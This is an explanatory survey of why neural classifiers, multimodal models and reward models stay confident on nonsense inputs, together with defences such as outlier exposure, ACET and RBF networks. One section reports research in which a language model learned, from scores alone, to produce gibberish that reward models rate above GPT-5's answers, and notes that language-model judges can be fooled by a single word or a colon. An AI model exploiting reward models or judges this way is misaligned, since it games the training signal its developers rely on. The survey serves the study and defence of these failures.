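Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud may look like a dog, but nobody thinks it is one. If a classifier must divide its probability among the listed classes, its output cannot represent this difference. "Baseball" may be the class that a stitched pattern most resembles, even though the picture doesn't show a baseball.

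This defence works only if the image contains something that marks the class in real photographs and favours it over similar classes. The chain-link fence image clearly meets this condition because it shows wire mesh. Red stitching is also fairly specific to baseballs. An orange curve is much weaker evidence for a volcano, because lighters and table lamps can have one too. People find nothing in gradient-made static that fits the label, so any relevant feature must be one that only networks can use. If independently trained networks give such an image the same label, the label is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but the shared feature could still be an artefact of how they all learned.

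Even a genuine feature does not justify the classifier's confidence in an unrecognisable image. In the stitching example, 98.9% was the correct probability for photographs, because stitching almost never appeared in them without a ball. But a search can produce any number of images with stitching and no ball, and the correct probability for those is zero.

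## Nonsense inputs to text classifiers, multimodal models and reward models

Image classifiers can stay confident when most of a photograph's pixels are missing, and text classifiers can stay confident when most of the words are. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this by deleting words from ordinary sentences until almost nothing was left. They used three tasks:

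- SQuAD: find the words in a paragraph that answer a question.
- SNLI: decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
- VQA: answer a question about a photograph.

### Deleting words while the answer holds

They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. The paragraph, the first sentence and the photograph stayed complete. Their method, input reduction, ranks each word by how much the network's confidence in its original answer y falls without it:

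importance of word i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

Computing each word's importance exactly would mean running the network once for every word, so the researchers estimated all the values together from the gradient. The method deletes the least important word, ranks the remaining words again, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. To find shorter inputs, the researchers also tried several of the least important words at each step instead of only one.

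The average question shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3 in SQuAD and from 6.2 to 2.3 in VQA. In SNLI, the average second sentence shrank from 7.5 words to 1.5. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. For example, a SQuAD network given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" answered correctly with 78% confidence. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the network gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

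Feng and colleagues checked whether the shortened inputs still made sense, using 200 examples per task that the network had answered correctly. One group of people saw the originals and another saw the shortened versions. In a separate test, people chose between the shortened version and a version cut to the same length by deleting words at random.

| Task | People's score on originals | On shortened inputs | Preferred shortened to random |
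|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, implied | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

The SQuAD scores measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's words. The network still answered all these shortened inputs correctly, because the method stops shortening an input before the answer changes.

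Some of the shortened inputs kept part of their meaning. One VQA question shrank from "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and a person looking at a yellow flower might well reply "yellow". The network's mistake is clearer when the method deleted an essential word. One SQuAD paragraph gives the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. The question asked where the Broncos practised, and the method deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the network's confidence stayed near 90% until the method also deleted "Where".

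Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which never requires a network to lower its confidence on nonsense inputs. They found similar results with versions of the SQuAD network saved throughout training, so overfitting late in training does not explain the results. The shortened inputs also affected other networks. Given 50 shortened SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, a network with a different design chose the same answer as the original network 81.3% of the time.

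Shared cues in the dataset may explain part of that agreement. Other researchers had found that a network could learn to classify SNLI's sentence pairs from the second sentence alone, because people's wording revealed the label. A single remaining word could be such a cue, much as a few scattered pixels can indicate the class of a photograph.

Training the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs helped somewhat. Afterwards, the method could shorten SQuAD questions only to 5.0 words on average, and people's score on the shortened questions rose to 51.6. The changes were smaller on the other tasks, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed almost the same.

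### Models that can answer in words

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability. These probabilities must still sum to one, but the model can combine tokens into a reply such as "This image is blank," which a classifier limited to the labels cat, dog and truck cannot express.

A prompt can remove this advantage by requiring one answer from a list. *LAION-C* (2025) reports a test in which GPT and Gemini models had to choose one of 16 categories for heavily distorted photographs. Their explanations sometimes described things that were not there, such as the head and front legs of a dog in a pixelated photograph of a fish. Guessing was reasonable because the photographs did contain an object, but the invented details made the guesses look like observations.

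Adding "none of the above" to the list of labels does not always help. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, took 400 photographs of objects in which people see a face and replaced the face-like part with a patch of its average colour. They asked several models to label the patch as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. One prompt gave only these names, another defined the first four as kinds of face and "other" as none of the above, and a third added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern. The table gives the share of plain patches that three small models labelled "human".

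| Model | Names only | Names with definitions | Hint about a face-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patches were the same throughout, so changing the wording was enough to switch two of the models between almost never and always reporting a human. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person in every one. SmolVLM called almost every photograph of a real face human, so it was not just avoiding the label.

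CLIP also matched the patches to descriptions of the categories. When "other" was described as "none of the above", the larger of two CLIP models labelled 86.8% of the patches human. When each category had several descriptions, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for "other", it labelled none of them human. The difference is probably because "none of the above" describes nothing visible, so an image cannot match it well.

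### Missing, black and noisy images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without providing the images. The questions covered 20 subjects. The researchers call a response a mirage if the model describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that there is no image. Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in AI testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

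Some of these mirages could be dangerous. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

A black image is closer to an unnatural input in the usual sense than a missing image is. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten models whose weights anyone can download in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They paired each of 1,000 questions with a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and an image from an unrelated field. Across these three kinds of image, the models answered as though the image supported the question between 45.0% and 88.2% of the time.

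Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest overall rate, but still did this for 73.9% of the black images, compared with 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of unrelated ones. Larger versions had lower overall rates, 38.6% at 32 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion. All these rates are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers, and when people checked a sample, only about 60% of the answers it had flagged were real cases.

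The wording of the prompt mattered here too. On a separate set of 500 questions, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its overall rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Telling it to decline when necessary reduced the rate to 7.0%, but the model also failed to answer 38.0% of the questions that came with the right image.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is

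H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose 95% of the bananas in a set of photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the photographs can answer "What colour is the banana?" with 95% confidence in yellow, for an average loss of 0.20. Using the photographs can reduce the loss by at most 0.20. If the question is which of ten equally common numbers is on a door, using the photographs can reduce the loss by up to 2.30. Training on questions with predictable answers therefore does little to teach a model to use the image. Many test questions are also predictable. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six common tests when given no images.

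The loss also doesn't measure what a model does with a black image if the training data contain none. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples. In examples with a black or wrong image, the correct response was to decline. The first three columns of numbers show the share of answers that treated the image as valid evidence.

| Further training | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Unrelated image | Valid questions declined |
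|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on answerable questions made the model answer almost everything. Adding black images to the training data fixed its response to black images but had almost no effect on its response to the other two kinds of input. Training on the full set of examples worked much better, but it also made the model refuse many questions unnecessarily.

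The test closest to pure static used partly noisy images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions about images, with "unknown" as an answer option, and counted how often the models chose it. They removed some images entirely, blacked out 75% of others, and blended others with random noise that made up 75% of the result.

| Model | No image | 75% black | 75% noise |
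|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Molmo-7B | 0% | 2% | 16% |

Some of the original image remained in the noisy pictures, and most models still answered better than chance, so "unknown" was not always the best answer. With no image, their accuracy fell close to chance, but six of the seven models never chose "unknown". Two of those six, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, chose it for about 80% of the noisy pictures, so they seem to respond to visible damage rather than to a lack of evidence.

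The tests on plain, black and noisy images all used open models, most of them small. Comparable figures for the leading chatbots of late 2026 are hard to find, and so are tests of chatbots on pure static or fooling images.

Part of the problem may arise before a model produces any words. An image-text model usually receives a picture through an encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes a test of eight encoders on white noise. Some of the numbers the encoders computed formed coherent patterns across the image, although the noise contained none. A search can also find images that exploit an encoder. Gupta and colleagues made nearly blank images for OpenCLIP that matched the chosen ImageNet class better than the other 999 in 94.1% of cases.

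### Random text and unknown facts

There is even less evidence about random text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives examples of language models responding to strings of random-looking characters. One Nemotron model correctly described its input as random-looking, then repeated a single symbol until it reached the length limit. Qwen3-14B first treated its string as a possible foreign language or encoding, then repeated a marker for calling outside software thousands of times before offering to help. These examples show that a model can recognise nonsense and still fail to respond properly, but they are extreme cases and don't show how often models handle random text sensibly.

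Declining to answer a meaningful question is a different skill from rejecting a nonsense input. An obscure factual question has a correct answer that the model may not know, but static has no correct label. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts might still describe a person when shown a plain grey square.

### Reward models and high-scoring gibberish

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers use these scores to train language models, adjusting the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model itself usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. If the preferred response scores r₁ and the other r₂, the usual loss is

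loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))))

When a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13, and a larger gap reduces it further. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, just as it would not change softmax probabilities. The loss compares only responses in the training data, most of which are readable text, so it does not determine the score of a string that resembles none of them. Unlike softmax confidence, which cannot exceed 100%, a reward score has no fixed maximum. Gibberish can therefore score higher than any good answer if it produces the internal values that raise the score.

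Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for gibberish that reward models score highly. They trained a language model to raise its score from a reward model, but scrambled its output before scoring. A language model represents each token as a number, and its vocabulary maps these numbers to text. In one version of the method, the researchers decoded the numbers with the reward model's vocabulary, which differed from the language model's. In the other, both models had the same vocabulary and the researchers shuffled it. Both versions turned fluent sentences into gibberish, so the language model had to learn which gibberish scored well. It received only the scores and had no access to the reward model's weights.

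The study tested two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 new prompts, the study compared eight strings of gibberish with an answer from GPT-5.

| Text | Llama version: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen version: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
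| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish from mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish from a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A string that mixed programming terms with fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

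Random tokens scored badly, so these reward models do not favour nonsense in general. Before training, gibberish from the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 on the Llama version, and only about 1% of it beat GPT-5's answers. The high scores came from a search, as with many fooling images. They could also depend on the whole string. When Zhang and colleagues cut the mismatched-vocabulary gibberish from its full 2,048 tokens to 1,792, its average score on the Llama version fell from above 30 to about 7.

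Ordinary training might not find the same strings, because developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, and the model starts out producing readable text. Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty and used scrambling to force the search away from normal language. Their experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a language model can find it using scores alone, which matters for any system that optimises a learned score.

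Some developers give the scoring model explicit rules about degenerate text. *ShopX* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose training uses another language model as a judge. The developers instruct the judge to give 0 out of 10 to garbled or repetitive text, and at most 4 to a response that starts well but continues with long stretches of irrelevant or repetitive text. Such rules work only if the judge applies them reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding the word "Solution" or a single colon got high scores from language-model judges regardless of the answer's quality.

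## Training on unnatural examples

Ordinary training includes no unnatural inputs, so an obvious remedy is to add some, called negative examples, and train the network not to assign them confidently to any of the original classes. One method adds a "none of these" class and labels every negative example with it. Another keeps only the original classes and adds a term to the loss that rewards the network for giving equal probability to every class on negative examples.

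### An extra class or uniform confidence

An extra class needs no new loss. The network has K + 1 outputs instead of K, and cross-entropy works as before. For uniform confidence, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes a widely used version in which the negative examples come from other datasets:

loss = average of −log p(y | x) + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

Here x is an ordinary training example, x′ is a negative example, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, the second term reaches its minimum of 2.30 when the classifier gives every class a probability of 10%. If it gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally among the others, the term rises to 6.12.

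The second term's slope with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it, which narrows the gaps between logits. *AOE* (2026) calls this effect "over-softening". The same weights produce the logits for ordinary images, so the gaps between those logits may shrink too.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the two methods estimate combinations of the same quantities. Let q be the probability that an input is an ordinary example rather than a negative one. Suppose there are ten classes, and q is 0.9 for a picture that is certainly a cat if it is ordinary. The best possible network with an extra class would report 90% for cat and 10% for "none of these". The best possible network trained for uniform confidence would report 91% for cat and 1% for each other class,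 if λ gives each ordinary image and each negative image equal weight.

Both answers depend on q, which compares the ordinary examples with the particular negative examples used in training. If an input resembles neither, the training examples don't determine q, so both answers depend on how the network generalises. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that a network trained to tell photographs from uniform noise may not learn much about other nonsensical inputs.

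### Retraining on fooling images

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues tried training networks with an extra class for unnatural images. They searched for images that an MNIST network would label confidently, added 6,000 images from these searches to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network and searched again. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, adding 1,000 images each time. Half the added images came from the start of a search and half from the end. By the last network, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set.

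Retraining did not protect the networks. The original network's median confidence in its fooling images was 99.99%. For the 14 retrained networks, the median ranged from 72.5% to 99.97% and was above 97% for all but the fourth and seventh.

The same method worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in a typical class, and trained a new AlexNet. Median confidence in new images from pattern-generating networks (CPPNs) fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

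Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. They gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. The network put 45 of them in the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect a style of drawing. Such a network may reject meaningful pictures in that style and still accept meaningless ones in other styles.

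In 2025, Gupta and colleagues retrained three ImageNet networks with an extra class, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. They changed only the last layer, which computes the logits as weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The table gives median confidence across the 1,000 original classes.

| Network | Search | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
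| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Raw pixels | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Raw pixels | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Raw pixels | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

SPOOF tried 150,000 changes per class on the retrained networks, up from 50,000 before, because the networks' confidence in its images was still rising at the original limit. Its results therefore show that retraining slowed the search but did not stop it. The other searches had the same limits before and after retraining.

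Retraining clearly helped in only one case, the raw-pixel search on ResNet-50. The search still fooled that network for 35.4% of the classes, and mean confidence was 16.1%. A longer search might have done better, as it did on the original AlexNet.

### How much the last layer explains

The two studies are most comparable on AlexNet. Both used the same kind of search and a similar number of fooling images, but median confidence fell by 76 percentage points in 2015 and by only 7 in 2025. The most obvious difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained every layer.

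When the earlier layers are fixed, the extra class can use only features that the network already computes. If a fooling image and a real photograph produce the same values just before the last layer, no last-layer weights can separate them. The metamer experiments found unrecognisable images that produce nearly the same values as real photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a last layer on its own may lack the capacity to resist worst-case inputs. In their experiments, training against changes to the values entering the last layer led to underfitting.

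However, training every layer is not enough either, because Nguyen and colleagues could still fool the MNIST networks they trained that way. Last-layer training can also help, as the ResNet-50 result shows. Gupta and colleagues concluded that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but they did not test SPOOF on a network with every layer retrained.

An extra class can work very well when nobody is searching for inputs that the network gets wrong. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) trained networks to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees, with 1,600 unrelated photographs as negative examples. The table shows how often a randomly chosen leaf picture got a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen picture from another collection. Guessing would give 50%.

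| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Uniform confidence | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |

None of the test collections supplied negative examples for training, so the extra class generalised to new kinds of photograph. The comparison between the two methods is less certain because Shah trained the networks differently. The extra-class network started from a general ImageNet network and had separate yes-or-no outputs, while the uniform-confidence network was an existing leaf classifier that Shah only lightly adjusted.

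### Training on noise

Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST maxout network on Gaussian noise, which cut its error rate on such noise from 98.35% to zero without reducing its accuracy on digits. But adjusting the noise by a single step along the gradient still produced images that the network got wrong.

Training on randomly altered images is an inefficient defence against adversarial ones because random changes mostly cancel out in a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues' usual network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training with random changes of the same size per pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial digits reduced it to 17.9%.

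Hein and colleagues applied the same idea to noise. They compared two methods, both of which lower the network's highest class probability on noise images. The simpler one is confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA):

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[maxₖ log pₖ(z)]

Here z is a noise image and E is the average over such images. With ten classes, the logarithm is 0 at full confidence and −2.30 at uniform confidence, so reducing the loss reduces confidence. The other method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the worst one nearby:

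loss = (1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[max over u near z of maxₖ log pₖ(u)]

An image u counts as near z if no pixel value differs by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the exact maximum confidence among these images is impractical, so ACET takes 40 small gradient steps that raise confidence and trains the network on the resulting image.

Half of the noise images were training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. Hein and colleagues blurred them all and stretched their contrast back to the full range. With λ set to 1, noise made up half of each training batch. They also made adversarial noise for testing, using 200 steps instead of the 40 used in training. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

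| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

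CEDA reduced confidence to the minimum on the noise it was trained on, but confidence returned to 98.5% on inputs found by searching close to that noise. ACET kept confidence low in both cases. Neither method much changed confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which show things like apples and bridges that belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes. Neither method raised the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

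Ordinary networks trained on the other datasets had average confidence of 46.3% (MNIST), 72.0% (SVHN) and 61.4% (CIFAR-100) on smoothed noise, and about 100% on adversarial noise. Both methods reduced confidence to the minimum on smoothed noise. On adversarial noise, CEDA failed for SVHN and CIFAR-100, leaving confidence at 94.6% and 98.5%, while ACET reduced it to 10.1% and 1.3%. For MNIST, CEDA did slightly better than ACET, with 10.2% compared to 16.2%.

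ACET's effect on real pictures depended on how similar they were to the training images. For the MNIST networks, it lowered confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. For the SVHN networks, it lowered confidence on pictures of classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8%.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested both methods again and compared them with outlier exposure, as researchers call the uniform-confidence method with negative examples from other datasets. They also introduced negative examples of their own, called OTIS. To make them, they compress the training images into short lists of numbers, find neighbouring regions whose lists point in very different directions, and turn blends of the two back into images. The results look like mixtures of classes. These are the average confidences for CIFAR-10 networks:

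| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET | Outlier exposure | OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 87.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| Another kind of noise | 85.6% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 98.9% | 43.0% | 10.0% | 91.2% | 26.4% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.2% | 55.8% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 64.8% |

CEDA and ACET reduced confidence to the minimum on uniform noise but left it above 60% on another kind of noise. Outlier exposure worked well on that second kind but failed on adversarial noise. OTIS was the most consistent, although it raised the CIFAR-10 error rate from 5.8% to 7.5%.

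The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. On one set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, average confidence was 43.8% with ordinary training, 44.4% with CEDA, 43.0% with ACET and 35.0% with OTIS.

### Photographs and synthetic images

*Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the aim of outlier exposure as learning "a more conservative concept" of the training data. Whether outlier exposure achieves this depends heavily on the negative examples.

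Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with photographs from 597 other classes as negative examples. This made it better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) used the same negative examples and network design but a different measure of uncertainty. Their network separated digits from CIFAR-10 pictures almost perfectly. The benefit may therefore depend on details of training and scoring as well as on the negative examples.

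Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures that belonged to the CIFAR-10 classes but differed in style or quality from the training images. Training a network to give low confidence to unfamiliar images can make it worse at recognising familiar objects in new conditions.

Adding many more classes of negative examples does not necessarily solve the problem. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test in which a classifier learned to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 others as negative examples. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures, the classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted 69.2% of pictures from other collections. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.6%, but did worse on a measure that averages over all thresholds.

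Image generators can supply negative examples closer to the training data. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the internal values of training images near a boundary between classes, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into pictures. On CIFAR-100, it accepted an average of 10.7% of outside images, compared with 40.3% for the best earlier method. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (2026) uses generated objects to train an extra class in an object detector.

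A generator also limits the examples a network trains on. *GOOD* (2025), which steers a diffusion model towards unusual images, acknowledges that its negative examples may lack diversity because they depend on what the diffusion model has learned. Generated pictures that look like photographs are unlikely to include anything like SPOOF's nearly black images.

### Worst-case negative examples

Outlier exposure can work well on unaltered pictures and still fail completely on slightly altered ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, or about 3% of the range. The table shows how often CIFAR-10 networks gave a random CIFAR-10 picture a higher familiarity score than a random picture of a house number.

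| Training | No changes | House numbers altered | CIFAR-10 pictures altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.9% | 51.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| HALO | 94.6% | 82.3% | 80.9% | 61.9% |

ATOM uses an extra class and alters some of its negative examples to make them harder to detect. This made it more resistant to altered house numbers, but small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures could still make the network reject them. HALO trains on altered versions of both ordinary and negative examples. It was much harder to fool but lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

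A two-dimensional example in the same paper shows how the boundaries move. It has two classes and two areas of negative examples, each surrounded by a margin for possible alterations. Training on altered class examples protected the margins around the classes but not those around the negative examples. Training on altered negative examples did the reverse, and also widened the region of low confidence around them. Training on both protected all the margins.

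*RODEO* (2025) proposes that negative examples for this kind of training should be varied, close to the ordinary data and clearly distinguishable from it. The last two requirements can conflict, because examples very close to the data are harder to distinguish from it. HALO's results concern small changes to existing pictures, so they don't show how HALO would respond to an unrestricted search for fooling images.

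### Beyond the negative examples

Negative examples move a classifier's boundary where they are placed, and the effect elsewhere depends on how the network generalises. The one-input network from the ReLU proof can illustrate this. Its training examples lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between the logits of A and B there is 4x. Suppose its developers add negative examples between 3 and 5 and train it to give both classes 50% there. This network fits all the examples:

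gap(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 3) + c·ReLU(x − 5)

The gap is 4x up to x = 1, falls to zero at x = 3 and stays there until x = 5. The last unit is off for every example, so the examples don't constrain c. At x = 12, the network is 99.9% confident in A if c is 1 and 99.9% confident in B if c is −1. Weight decay would push c towards zero, but even c = 0.01 would produce a gap of 10 after x increased by another 1,000.

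Negative examples can cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The altered versions that ACET considers for one CIFAR-10 noise image span at most 0.6 of each pixel's range, so together they fill less than 10⁻⁶⁸¹ of that space by volume. ACET's success on new noise must therefore come from generalisation, which can fail on images unlike its training noise.

ACET also leaves the network piecewise affine, so the theorem about far-away inputs still applies. Hein and colleagues repeated their test with scaled-up uniform noise on ACET networks.

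| Training images | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became certain, but only at a larger factor. On CIFAR-100, the factor was the same as with ordinary training. On MNIST, the factor is finite but so large that this limit hardly matters in practice.

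The SVHN result shows that gaps can remain among valid images too. Multiplying uniform noise by 49.8 pushes about 98% of its values above the maximum, so clipping them to the valid range leaves the images almost completely white. These images look nothing like the smoothed noise used in training, and the network gave half of them labels with more than 95% confidence.

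## Networks built to lose confidence with distance

Training on noise does not remove asymptotic overconfidence, so other designs change the formula that computes the probabilities. With these designs, confidence must level off or fall to that of a uniform prediction as an input moves away from the data. The oldest such design is the RBF network, which made no errors on Goodfellow and colleagues' Gaussian noise.

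### Scores that fade with distance

An RBF network stores a set of points, such as the training examples, and computes each logit from the input's closeness to them:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance from the input x to the stored point xₗ, αₖₗ is that point's weight for class k, and γ controls how quickly the point's influence fades with distance. With γ = 1, a point contributes 37% of its weight at a distance of 1 and about 0.01% at a distance of 3.

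In Theorem 3.2, Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input must be for confidence to become nearly uniform. Let r be the distance to the nearest stored point. For each pair of classes, add up the differences between their weights over all the stored points, ignoring signs, and let α be the largest of these totals. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

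The upper limit holds because every stored point is at least r away, which keeps the gap between any two logits to at most α exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this no larger than ln(1 + Kε), so no probability can exceed (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. The lower limit follows in the same way.

Suppose γ = 1, α = 10, K = 10 and ε = 0.01. Then each of the ten classes gets a probability between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of √(ln(10 / ln 1.1)) ≈ 2.16. Doubling all the weights raises this distance only to 2.31. With the original weights, lowering γ to 0.01 raises it to 21.6, which is still less than the maximum distance of 28 between two MNIST images. The theorem can therefore apply to images with valid pixel values, unlike the theorem about ReLU networks.

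But an RBF network also loses confidence on genuine members of a class that are far from its stored points. Shifting a handwritten digit by a few pixels changes many of the image's values, and if the shifted digit is as far from the stored points as a patch of static, the network will have equally low confidence in both. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true members that get a positive answer. A linear unit has high recall but may have low precision because it responds to everything in a certain direction, while an RBF unit has high precision and low recall because it responds only near one point.

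A shallow RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial MNIST digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%. A maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. The RBF network was also unsure about ordinary test digits, with an average confidence of 60.6%.

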